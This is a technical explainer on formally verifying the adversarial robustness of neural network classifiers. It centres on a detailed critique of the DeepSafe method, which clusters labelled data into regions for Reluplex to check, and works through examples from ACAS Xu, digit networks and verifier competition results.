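# Checking the adversarial robustness of neural networks with the structure of their training data

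## What a robustness check needs to know about the data

A neural network classifier is adversarially robust when small changes to an input cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Many networks that do well on ordinary tests are not robust. Existing programs can prove that a given network is robust over a given set of inputs, but someone has to choose the set, and most tasks have no specification that defines it. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) proposes deriving the set from labelled data. Where many examples with the same label lie close together, the network should give that label to every input in the region they occupy. Several other methods use the same idea but define the regions differently.

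### Classifiers, distances and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a list of $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each possible label $k$. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so $n$ is 3,072. The *network label*, $F(x)$, is the label with the best score. The *true label* is the one the input should have, whether or not anyone has recorded it.

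An *adversarial example* is an input that a network misclassifies even though it is close to a correctly classified input with the same true label. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) shows photographs of cars beside slightly altered copies, which a person still sees as cars but a highly trained network labelled as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse. An adversarial example made for one network can also be misclassified by another, so an attacker may not need access to the attacked network's weights.

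"Close" needs a definition, and three are in common use:

$$\|x-x'\|_1=\sum_i|x_i-x'_i|,\qquad \|x-x'\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2},\qquad \|x-x'\|_\infty=\max_i|x_i-x'_i|.$$

If a picture of three grey pixels changes from (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7, 0.6), on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the pixel values change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The $L_1$ distance between the two pictures is 0.5, the $L_2$ distance is 0.3 and the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.2.

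The choice of distance can reverse which of two changes to a real image counts as larger, and none of the three distances measures what a person would notice. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small colour photograph by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, gives an $L_\infty$ distance of about 0.004 and an $L_1$ distance of about 12. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under all three. The overall shift is therefore much smaller than the single-value change under $L_\infty$ but much larger under $L_1$.

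### Local and global robustness

*Local robustness* means that the network label stays the same everywhere within a stated distance $\varepsilon$ of one input $x_0$:

$$\forall x'.\ \|x'-x_0\|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F(x')=F(x_0).$$

An equivalent definition of robustness uses the network's scores. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin at $x$ as $\mu(x)=\min_{k\neq y}\,(f_y(x)-f_k(x))$, which is the score of the correct label $y$ minus the highest score among the other labels. The network is robust at $x_0$ exactly when the smallest margin in the region is above zero. Under $L_\infty$ the region is a box, because each coordinate can vary within its interval $[x_{0,i}-\varepsilon,\ x_{0,i}+\varepsilon]$ independently of the others.

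The formula for local robustness doesn't include the true label of $x_0$, so a network that mislabels $x_0$ and everything around it in the same way still satisfies the formula. People therefore normally run the check only around inputs that the network classifies correctly.

It is tempting to drop $x_0$ and ask for the property everywhere at once:

$$\forall x,x'.\ \|x-x'\|<\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F(x)=F(x').$$

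No useful classifier can give the same label to every pair of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other. If a network correctly labels one image as a 3 and another as an 8, we can blend the first into the second through a sequence of images, each within $\varepsilon$ of the next. The label changes from 3 to 8 along the sequence, so at least two neighbouring images must have different labels. This argument works for any positive $\varepsilon$ and any classifier that uses more than one label, even a perfect one, as long as the input space has no gaps.

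Gopinath and colleagues object that the global formula fails at legitimate boundaries and is inefficient to check. They also discuss a refinement that requires the scores of close inputs, rather than their labels, to agree to within a tolerance. This may handle boundaries, but somebody still has to find by hand the regions where the condition should hold. Any workable rule has to exempt the places where the answer ought to change, and we cannot use the network to identify them because the check is meant to test the network's own boundaries.

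### How a verifier works

The obvious way to test a network's robustness is to attack it. Methods such as projected gradient descent start from $x_0$ and repeatedly step in the direction that most favours a wrong label, while staying within the permitted distance. A successful attack produces an adversarial example, but a failed one doesn't prove that the network is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. A *verifier* is a program that proves a property for every input in a region or returns a counterexample, unless it runs out of time.

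Most verifiers handle networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each of these neurons computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs $\max(0,z)$. When $z$ is positive, the neuron is on and outputs $z$; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. In either state, the output is a linear function of the input. The verifier searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input for which some wrong label scores at least as high as the expected one. It expresses the limits of the region, the weighted sums and the condition on the scores as linear constraints. If every neuron's state were known, the whole query would be a linear programme, which computers solve quickly.

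Checking a network can take a lot of computation because the on/off states of its ReLUs are not known. The standard test case is *ACAS Xu*, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks of 300 neurons each, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report of an annual contest between verifiers. Three hundred on/off choices make $2^{300}$ combinations, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a general-purpose solver may end up examining every combination, and the number of linear problems it solves is then exponential in the number of ReLUs.

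*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones choosing whether each neuron is on or off. Its algorithm extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for solving linear programmes. It holds a tentative value for every variable and temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input. It repairs the linear constraints first, then the ReLUs that are still inconsistent, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when repair is not enough. Often many neurons never need a split. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how version 2.0 of *Marabou*, the successor to Reluplex, also adds up the violations of all the ReLU constraints and drives the total down.

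No such device removes the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, meaning a proposed solution is easy to check but every known general method may need exponential time to find one. Their proof translates the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a network. Solving the puzzle means finding yes/no values that make every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three terms by "or". The clause "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", for example, becomes the neuron $\max(0,\ 1-a-(1-b)-c)$, which outputs 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. Each input can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so the network also needs a condition that forces $a$ to be exactly 0 or 1. Requiring $a-\max(0,\,2a-1)$ to be 0 does this, because the expression is 0 only at those two values. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input satisfies all these conditions could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle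 quickly.

Small regions are easier to verify because the verifier can determine in advance whether many of the neurons are on or off. Consider a neuron with $z = x_1-2x_2+0.3$ and a box around the point (0.6, 0.2), where $z$ is 0.5. If each coordinate can move by 0.1, $z$ stays between 0.2 and 0.8, so the neuron is always on and its ReLU becomes a linear equation. If each can move by 0.2, $z$ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1 and the verifier has to consider both states. A region that leaves 20 neurons undecided has at most about a million combinations of on and off states, however large the rest of the network is.

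Today's leading verifiers use *bound propagation*, which carries guaranteed lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. When a neuron's input $z$ has limits $l < 0 < u$, its sign is undecided, and the verifier replaces the ReLU with straight lines above and below it; the upper line is $\frac{u}{u-l}(z-l)$. If the final limits keep the score of every wrong label below that of the expected one, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier splits the region or fixes a neuron's state and computes new limits for each part, a procedure called *branch-and-bound*. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows that Reluplex fits the same scheme, with relaxation for the neurons whose sign is unknown. A verifier that stops after the first set of limits is *incomplete*. Its proofs are sound, but it may return "unknown" even when a proof exists.

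The limits are tighter when the method accounts for which quantities come from the same input. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, $y_1=x_1+x_2$, and $y_2=x_1-x_2$. The sum of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that keeps only the separate ranges of $y_1$ and $y_2$ gets −4 to 4, which is twice the true width. Over many layers, this excess width can grow until the limits are useless.

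### What verifiers can handle now

The 2026 competition ran thirteen tools; the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. That figure flatters the field somewhat, since almost a third of the queries concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Results for individual benchmarks say more:

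| Benchmark (results of α,β-CROWN, from Ladner and colleagues) | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

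Queries on ACAS Xu once took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Among larger networks, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about two thousand times as large as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 query and just over three fifths of the transformer queries. Some of the VGG-16 queries let only one pixel vary, which leaves few neurons undecided. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The benchmark designers had also removed the easy cases for the transformers and CIFAR-100, so the table understates what verifiers achieve on an ordinary batch of images.

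Even networks trained with verification in mind can be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed one of the competition's benchmarks, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six image networks trained to be provably robust, allowing 1,000 seconds for each query. It left 2,994 unsettled, including 14 per cent of the queries about the worst network. Memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two graphics processors and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks, without changing the computed limits.

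A verifier's claim to have proved a network robust can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. Usually nobody knows the right answer to a competition query. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most cases with a known adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose an unsound verifier. Troxell and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown answers by constructing networks whose robustness follows from their design. They used these networks to find several numerical tolerance problems and a programming error in popular verifiers.

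### The missing specification

Even a flawless verifier can establish only what label the network assigns, not whether that label is correct. Huang and colleagues distinguish the function the network computes, which the verifier has in full, from the labelling a human would give, which the network is supposed to approximate but nobody can write down. Engineers could state properties for ACAS Xu in terms of physical quantities, but there is no such statement for "this is a picture of a car".

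A robustness check relies on the assumption that all images in a user-specified region around a given image have the same true label. Everything the verifier establishes depends on the choice of region. If the region crosses a real boundary, it might contain some 3s and some 8s. A network that follows the boundary correctly would then give different answers within the region, and the verifier would report a "counterexample" even though the network had made no error. If the network instead answered 3 throughout, the verifier would prove that its answer was constant, which would mean that it got every 8 in the region wrong.

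Robustness checks usually use a very small radius, which makes it unlikely that the region being checked includes images of another class. The transformer benchmark allows each colour value to change by 1/255, and Kaulen's benchmark allows between 1/255 and 8/255. But for each network in these benchmarks, the radius is the same for every image, whether the nearest image of another class is very different or almost identical. The choice of radius reflects convention and the computational limits of verifiers more than knowledge of the images themselves.

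Labelled data provides better evidence about the human function, because each labelled example records its value at one point. A group of examples with the same label, with no differently labelled examples among them, is some evidence that the inputs between them share that label. A *candidate region* is a set of inputs chosen from data in this way and presumed to share one true label. It becomes a *verified region* once a verifier has proved that the network gives every input in it the expected label. The proof covers only the network, so the true label is still a presumption, and three questions help to judge how far to trust it.

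A robustness check depends on whether the presumed label is right throughout the region. A single correctly labelled example of another class inside the region is enough to show that it isn't. Labelled examples can't fully confirm the label, because a region contains far more inputs than anyone will label. Support for it can come from held-out data (labelled examples used neither to train the network nor to build the regions), from people who inspect samples, or from knowledge of the physical process behind the inputs.

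The *coverage* of a robustness check is the share of the input space inside its verified regions, measured either by volume or by how often realistic inputs fall inside them. A box that extends 1/255 either way around a 3,072-value photograph fills at most $(2/255)^{3072}$ of the space of possible images, a decimal point followed by more than 6,000 zeros. Even a million such boxes would cover almost none of the space. Most of that space is static that no camera will ever record, so frequency is often the more useful measure. Boxes this small are likely to have low coverage by frequency too, because a new photograph will nearly always differ from every stored one by more than 1/255 in at least one value.

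Regions built from one collection of examples reflect where and how someone gathered it, and future inputs may not resemble that collection. For example, Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan designed the competition's traffic-sign networks and trained them on German road signs. Ladner and colleagues report that one of these networks correctly classifies 96 per cent of German test images, 88 per cent of Belgian ones and 82 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the comparison includes only kinds of sign that also occur in the German set.

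## DeepSafe: turning clusters of labelled data into regions to verify

DeepSafe groups labelled inputs into clusters, draws a ball around the centre of each cluster, and has a verifier check whether the network gives the cluster's label to everything in the ball. Gopinath and colleagues presented it in October 2018 at ATVA, a conference on automated verification, a year after the preprint. DeepSafe uses an existing clustering algorithm and an existing verifier, and adds a hypothesis about how far from the centre of a cluster its label should hold.

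### Splitting the data until each cluster has one label

Gopinath and colleagues start with every input that has a recorded correct label, whether it comes from the training, validation or test set. This gives the clustering more examples but leaves no held-out data for testing the regions afterwards.

The clustering algorithm is *k-means*, which divides a set of points into $k$ clusters. It starts with $k$ random centres, then repeatedly assigns every point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points. It stops when no point changes cluster, and the final mean of each cluster is its *centroid*. Every point is then nearest to its own cluster's centroid, but the clusters may not be the tightest possible, and a different random start can give a different result.

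Ordinary k-means does not use labels. DeepSafe first runs k-means with $k$ set to the number of different labels in the data. If a cluster contains more than one label, DeepSafe runs k-means again on that cluster, with $k$ set to the number of labels in it. It repeats this until every cluster is pure, meaning that all its examples have the same label.

Suppose each input is a single number, with examples labelled A at 0, 1, 2 and 9 and examples labelled B at 4 and 5. There are two labels, so $k$ is 2. From starting centres at 2 and 5, k-means forms the groups {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 9}, whose centroids are 1 and 6. Their midpoint is 3.5, so no example changes groups and k-means stops. The cluster {0, 1, 2} is pure, but {4, 5, 9} contains both labels, so it is split again into {4, 5} and {9}. Label A now has two clusters because its examples lie on both sides of the Bs.

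With starting centres at 0 and 9, the same data give {0, 1, 2, 4} and {5, 9}. This grouping is also stable, and both clusters have mixed labels. Further splitting leaves 4 and 5 in separate clusters, so label B has no cluster of more than one example. A cluster with one member has a radius of zero, so its region contains no other input. Gopinath and colleagues suggest using a large number of very small clusters to diagnose problems. Where the data are sparse, there may be too few examples. Where they are dense, noise or redundant input values may be forcing repeated splits, and clustering on a smaller number of more abstract features may work better.

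The MATLAB code in the preprint differs from this description by treating the label as a coordinate. Each row of the aircraft data holds five input values and a label, and the code passes all six columns to k-means. Two examples therefore count as closer together if their labels have neighbouring numbers. If the experiments used the code as printed, the arbitrary numbering of the labels influenced the clusters.

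### From a cluster to a region

DeepSafe computes two radii for each cluster. $R$ is the largest distance from the centroid to any of the cluster's examples, and $r$ is the average distance. A ball of radius $R$ would contain the whole cluster, but its outer parts may have few examples in them and may reach into another class. DeepSafe therefore uses the smaller radius $r$. If the cluster has centroid $\mathrm{cen}$ and label $l$, the hypothesis is

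$$\|x-\mathrm{cen}\|\le r\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{label}(x)=l,$$

where $\mathrm{label}(x)$ is the true label of $x$. The ball is the candidate region.

In the cluster {0, 1, 2}, the distances from the centroid are 1, 0 and 1, so the largest distance $R$ is 1 and the average $r$ is 2/3. The region is [0.33, 1.67], which leaves out the training points 0 and 2 even though both are known to be As. In the cluster {4, 5}, both examples are 0.5 from the centroid at 4.5, so $r$ equals $R$ and the region is [4, 5]. The two are equal in every cluster of two, so using $r$ instead of $R$ does not shrink the region.

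Nothing between 1.67 and 4 belongs to a region. The label changes somewhere between 2 and 4, and DeepSafe doesn't locate the change. Gopinath and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a change of label near a real boundary may be perfectly acceptable. However, DeepSafe also skips inputs on which mistakes are likely. Gopinath and colleagues expect networks to be less accurate around the edges of clusters and suggest using other robustness checks there.

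The next step is to rank the clusters by density, which is $n/r$ for a cluster of $n$ examples. The cluster {0, 1, 2} has a density of 3 ÷ (2/3) = 4.5, and {4, 5} has a density of 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. Gopinath and colleagues assume that the hypothesis holds in dense clusters and disregard sparse ones. They begin with the densest cluster rather than setting a density threshold.

With more than one input value, $n/r$ is a poor measure of how closely the examples are packed. For example, in five dimensions, a cluster of 1,000 examples with an average radius of 10 and a cluster of 10 examples with an average radius of 0.1 both have a density of 100 by this definition. But the volume of a five-dimensional ball grows with the fifth power of its radius, so the smaller cluster has a hundred million times as many examples per unit of volume. A large, sparse cluster can therefore rank high.

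The preprint gives two reasons for believing the hypothesis. The first is that it "seems undesirable" for a network to change its answer within the average distance of a dense cluster's centroid. This is a preference about the network's behaviour and doesn't establish whether the true label changes there. The second reason is better. Gopinath and colleagues argue that clustering can be accurate in the immediate neighbourhood of known examples, even though it would make a poor classifier for inputs in general. They add that irrelevant input values can reduce this accuracy. For instance, the background of a photograph affects the distance between two images but doesn't change what the object in front of it is.

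The hypothesis also assumes that every input has exactly one true label. Leino and Fredrikson's *Relaxing Local Robustness* gives the example of an image that contains subjects from two classes, where the choice between the two labels may be arbitrary. In a region with many such images, a change in the network's answer is not necessarily an error.

### A pure cluster can give a mixed region

DeepSafe sets a region's radius from the spread of the cluster's own examples. It doesn't measure the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so a region can contain examples that contradict its label.

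Suppose the points labelled A are at −6, 2.9 and 3.1, and those labelled B are at 3.8 and 10.2. If k-means starts from 2.9 and 3.8, it puts the As in one cluster and the Bs in the other. The centroids are then 0 and 7, and the grouping is stable because every A is below the halfway point of 3.5 and every B is above it. Each cluster has only one label, so DeepSafe makes no further splits. The distances of the As from their centroid are 6, 2.9 and 3.1, which average 4. The region for label A is therefore [−4, 4], which contains the B at 3.8.

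K-means puts 3.8 with the Bs because it is closer to 7 than to 0, but the region for A includes every input within 4 of the centroid at 0, even if another centroid is closer. The distant example at −6 raises the average distance enough to extend this region past the halfway point between the centroids. The region for B is [3.8, 10.2], so the two regions overlap between 3.8 and 4, where the hypothesis would require every input to have both labels.

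Starting k-means from −6 and 10.2 would have avoided the problem here. It first separates −6 from the rest, and later splits leave 2.9 and 3.1 in their own small cluster. But even the best possible grouping can produce a mixed region. For example, in three dimensions, three As could lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at a distance of 1 from its centre, with ten Bs almost on top of one another 0.9 above the centre. The tightest division into two clusters separates the As from the Bs. The region for A is then a ball of radius 1 around the centre of the triangle, which contains all ten Bs.

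Gopinath and colleagues recognise that the right label is uncertain where clusters with different labels overlap, and say that reducing the radius can exclude such areas. This often works, but not always, as these examples show. Ranking by density doesn't reliably remove the faulty regions either. In the one-dimensional example, the A cluster has a density of 0.75 and the B cluster 0.625, so DeepSafe would check the mixed region first.

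Before calling the verifier, a program can measure the distance from each centroid to the nearest example with a different label and keep the radius below that distance. This takes little computation and removes every contradiction that can be found using the existing examples. For the A cluster in the one-dimensional example, the radius would have to be less than 3.8.

### One query for each wrong label

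DeepSafe gives each region to the verifier Reluplex as a series of separate queries. For a region with label $l$ and a wrong label $l'$, the query is whether there is an input $x$ such that

$$\|x-\mathrm{cen}\|_1\le r\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{score}(x,l')\ge\mathrm{score}(x,l).$$

If no such input exists, the network has *targeted robustness* against $l'$ in that region, meaning $l'$ always scores lower than the expected label $l$. If the same holds for every wrong label, the network assigns $l$ to every input in the region, and the candidate region is verified. Reluplex works with the scores before the network's final softmax function turns them into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so leaving it out doesn't affect the comparison. In the ACAS Xu networks, the lowest score determines the label, so the inequality is reversed.

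Because DeepSafe checks each wrong label with a separate query, it can prove a region safe against some labels even if it can't for others. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's network that classifies traffic lights. Mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable, but mistaking green for red, or red for green, is not. If the network classifies some inputs in a region of green lights as yellow, the region isn't fully verified, but a proof of targeted robustness against red is still useful.

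A query can fail for a label that the network never gives in the region. Suppose an image in the green region scores 2 for green, 3 for red and 4 for yellow. It is a counterexample for red, because red scores higher than green, but the network labels it yellow. Gopinath and colleagues note that a counterexample for $l'$ need not be an input to which the network gives the label $l'$. To check whether the network ever gives the label red, the query would also have to require that red score at least as high as yellow. Guo, Wan and colleagues, in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use this narrower definition, under which a network is robust against a label if it never gives that label. The two definitions can differ for a single label, but requiring every wrong label to pass amounts to the same thing under both, apart from ties.

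DeepSafe tries the wrong labels in descending order of their scores at the centroid. If the scores there are 5 for the expected label, 4.2 for B and 1 for C, it tries B before C. Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists, so DeepSafe starts with the runner-up, which seems the label most likely to outscore the expected one nearby.

Guo and colleagues found that the runner-up isn't always the best label to try first, because which label is most likely to produce a counterexample can change with the size of the region. In their example, a network shown an image of a 7 assigns a probability of 72 per cent to 7, 15 per cent to 3 and 6 per cent to 9. When each pixel can change by up to 5, the label most likely to produce a counterexample is 3. When each pixel can change by up to 7, the label most likely to do so is 9, and 3 falls to third place.

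Their alternative computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for every label's score over the whole region, then subtracts the expected label's lower limit from each wrong label's upper limit. In a small worked example, the expected label scores between 1 and 14, and three wrong labels have ranges of 4 to 24, −11 to 0 and −4 to 8. The wrong label with an upper limit of 24 ranks first, with a difference of 23, and the one with an upper limit of 8 ranks second, with a difference of 7. The remaining label needs no query because its score is at most 0, which is below the expected label's minimum of 1.

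Guo and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 218 times with a tool called DeepZ, mainly from skipping queries for impossible labels. Another tool, Neurify, already discarded such labels, so only the new order could help, and the largest speed-up was 4.55 times. The order was sometimes wrong. In one setting, the computed limits were so loose that the label ranked fourth produced counterexamples more often than the label ranked first.

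The order of the queries matters less for DeepSafe than for a method that stops at the first counterexample. DeepSafe is meant to give a separate result for each wrong label, so it continues after a failure. Changing the order can't change any answer the verifier reaches, only which queries finish before time runs out. The queries are also independent, so a user with enough computers could run them all at once.

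### Clustering with L2 and verifying with L1

DeepSafe uses the $L_2$ distance to cluster data for the aircraft networks, which have five inputs. It uses $L_1$ for the digit images, which have 784, citing evidence that $L_2$ becomes less useful for judging closeness as the number of dimensions grows. Reluplex can handle only $L_1$, because it accepts constraints built from ReLUs but not the squares in an $L_2$ limit. The absolute values in an $L_1$ limit can be written as sums of two ReLUs, $|t|=\max(0,t)+\max(0,-t)$.

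For the aircraft networks, DeepSafe therefore takes the average $L_2$ distance $r$ from the clustering and uses the same number as an $L_1$ limit in the query. The preprint justifies this with the inequality $\|x-\mathrm{cen}\|_1\le\|x-\mathrm{cen}\|_2$, which is the wrong way round. Writing $d_i$ for the change in coordinate $i$,

$$\Big(\sum_i|d_i|\Big)^2=\sum_i d_i^2+\sum_{i\ne j}|d_i||d_j|\ \ge\ \sum_i d_i^2,$$

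so the $L_2$ distance is never larger than the $L_1$ distance.

The preprint's conclusion is nevertheless correct. Any input within $r$ of the centroid under $L_1$ is also within $r$ under $L_2$, so the $L_1$ ball lies inside the $L_2$ ball. Any counterexample the verifier finds is therefore in the intended region. However, a proof covers only the part of the region inside the $L_1$ ball, as Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge.

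In five dimensions that part is small. The coordinate axes divide the $L_1$ ball into $2^5=32$ equal pieces, each with a volume of $r^5/5!$. The volume of the $L_2$ ball is $8\pi^2r^5/15$. Therefore

$$\frac{V_1}{V_2}=\frac{32/120}{8\pi^2/15}\approx\frac{0.267}{5.264}\approx 0.051.$$

A completed proof covers only the $L_1$ ball, which fills about 5 per cent of the volume of the $L_2$ ball that the clustering produced. In two dimensions it would fill 64 per cent. The $L_1$ ball extends to the full distance $r$ from the centroid only when a single input value changes. When all five change by equal amounts, it stops at $r/\sqrt5$, about 0.45 of the way to the edge of the $L_2$ ball. The proof therefore omits many inputs that differ from the centroid in several values at once.

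The smaller ball may not contain any of the examples that justified the region. For instance, if there are four examples at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), their centroid is (0, 0), and each is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ from it under $L_2$, so $r$ is 1.41. Under $L_1$ each is 2 from the centroid, so all four are outside the region that the verifier checks.

Other shapes would cover more of the region. A box that extends $r/\sqrt5$ in each direction also fits inside the five-dimensional $L_2$ ball and fills about 11 per cent of it, twice as much as the $L_1$ ball. The verifier could also check an $L_1$ ball of radius $\sqrt5\,r$, which contains the whole $L_2$ ball and has about 2.8 times its volume. A proof would then cover the entire region, but a counterexample might fall outside it, which could be checked by computing a single $L_2$ distance. Larger regions also take longer to verify.

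Using $L_1$ from the beginning, as with the digit images, avoids the mismatch but creates a smaller problem. The mean minimises the sum of squared $L_2$ distances, while the median of each coordinate minimises the sum of $L_1$ distances. If k-means combines $L_1$ distances with means, as the preprint's general description implies, moving a centre to the mean can increase the sum of $L_1$ distances from the cluster's points to their centre.

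### From the network label to the true label

When every query for a region finishes without a counterexample, the verifier has proved that the network gives the label $l$ to all the inputs it checked. The queries compare only the network's scores, so they don't establish the hypothesis that $l$ is the true label of all these inputs, although the preprint concludes that they do.

With the region [−4, 4], a network that misclassifies a training example can pass verification, while one that classifies every example correctly can fail. One network answers A below 4.5 and B above. The verifier proves that it answers A throughout the region, although the training point at 3.8 is a B. A second network switches from A to B at 3.5 and classifies all five examples correctly, but the verifier returns a counterexample, such as 3.8.

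In the abstract of the 2018 version, Gopinath and colleagues claim that inputs in a safe region are "guaranteed to be classified correctly". That guarantee depends on the hypothesis as well as the proof. Counterexamples also depend on the hypothesis, so DeepSafe's final step gives them to a user or an expert, who decides whether they are real mistakes. A proof produces no input to inspect, so a wrong label is harder to notice in a region that has passed verification.

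The preprint's own discussion of its limitations contradicts the claim that a proof establishes the hypothesis. It describes "invalid safety regions", where the cluster and the network agree on a label but some of the inputs should have a different one, and attributes them to unrepresentative training data. Suppose the inputs around 1.2 are in fact Bs, but nobody has collected an example of them. The cluster {0, 1, 2} would be unchanged. A network trained on those examples would probably answer A at 1.2, and the verifier would confirm that answer. Agreement between the cluster and the network is weak evidence that the label is correct, because both are derived from the same examples.

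### When the network labels its own data

Gopinath and colleagues suggest that DeepSafe can work without training data. A user would generate random inputs, label them with a trained network, cluster the results and check that the labels are valid. If the network under test also supplies the labels, DeepSafe checks it against labels that include its own mistakes.

Suppose inputs range from 0 to 10 and the true label changes from A to B at 2, but the network's output switches from A to B at 5. Evenly spread random inputs, labelled by the network, form two clusters that meet at 5, each with a single label. The A cluster has its centroid at 2.5 and an average radius of 1.25, so its region is [1.25, 3.75]. The verifier proves that the network outputs A everywhere in this region, yet the true label is B in 70 per cent of it.

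Gopinath and colleagues claim that one advantage of DeepSafe is that its regions depend on the data and not on the network's parameters. If the network under test supplies the labels, the regions depend on its parameters too. DeepSafe can still find small areas where the network's output differs from its output on nearby inputs, if the random inputs missed those areas, but it can't detect a large area where the network is consistently wrong. Labels from a second network would expose disagreements between the two networks, but not the mistakes they share.

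The result then depends on the user's check of the labels. In this example 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, so a user would soon notice. But if the network mislabelled only one input in a thousand, the user would have to label a substantial data set by hand, about 3,000 random inputs, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one mistake.

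## What DeepSafe found in aircraft, digit and driver networks

Gopinath and colleagues tried DeepSafe on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They already had labels for both datasets, so they didn't need to use either network to label its own inputs. DeepSafe fully verified 18 regions in the aircraft network and none in the digit network.

| Results from the 2017 preprint | Aircraft network | Digit network |
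|---|---|---|
| Labelled inputs | 2,662,704 | 60,000 |
| Values per input | 5 | 784 |
| Clusters with more than one example | 7,100 | 4,524 |
| Clusters with a single example | 146 | 3,029 |
| Clusters checked | 40 | 10 |
| Regions fully verified | 18 | 0 |

In the abstract of the 2018 conference version, Gopinath and colleagues report that DeepSafe identified many safe regions in the two networks and some adversarial examples of interest, but they give no counts.

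### The aircraft network and its data

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing when the preprint appeared. The system chooses one of five advisories: strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right or "clear of conflict". Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the unmanned aircraft, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

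The designers made a separate network for each combination of nine values for the time and five previous advisories, which gives 45 networks. The time and previous advisory are constant within each network, leaving five inputs. Gopinath and colleagues tested only one network, so their results don't cover the other 44.

The preprint describes this network as having 8 hidden layers of 300 ReLUs each, which is almost certainly a mistake. Ladner and colleagues give 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters for the whole network. Eight hidden layers of 300 neurons would need about 635,000 parameters. Six hidden layers of 50 neurons would need 13,305, and counting the input and output layers makes eight. The difference matters because a verifier that can handle 300 ReLUs may fail on 2,400.

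The labelled inputs probably come from a table. ACAS X systems choose advisories by looking up scores in tables computed in advance for a discrete set of encounters, and the ACAS Xu networks are a compact replacement for those tables. The number of labelled inputs, 2,662,704, is exactly 41 × 41 × 1,584, which would fit a regular grid with 41 values for each of the two angles. According to the preprint, the same combination of heading and speeds can also occur many times within a cluster, which would be unlikely in measurements from real flights.

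If the data form a grid, the labels are more reliable than most because they are the advisories the network is supposed to reproduce. But a cluster's density then depends on how finely the designers spaced the grid, so it might not reflect how often the encounters in that cluster happen.

The scaling of the five inputs also affects the clusters, but the preprint doesn't explain it. If the distance to the intruder were in feet and the angles in radians, k-means would treat a difference of one foot as equal to one radian, or about 57 degrees, and would group encounters almost entirely by distance and speed. Rescaling the inputs to similar ranges avoids this, but it still requires deciding how many feet count as much as one degree.

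### Forty of 7,100 clusters

The clusters with more than one example contain 375 examples on average. Gopinath and colleagues sorted them by density and ran the verifier Reluplex on the 40 densest, which is 0.56 per cent of the 7,100. They allowed 12 hours for each cluster, which needed four queries, one for each wrong advisory.

Reluplex proved all four queries for 18 of the 40 clusters. For 9 others it proved some queries and ran out of time on the rest, so the network is known to have targeted robustness against only some of the wrong advisories there. It ran out of time on every query for 3 clusters and found counterexamples for 6. The preprint doesn't say what happened to the other 4. Reluplex therefore fully verified 45 per cent of the regions Gopinath and colleagues set out to check, or half of those with a reported result.

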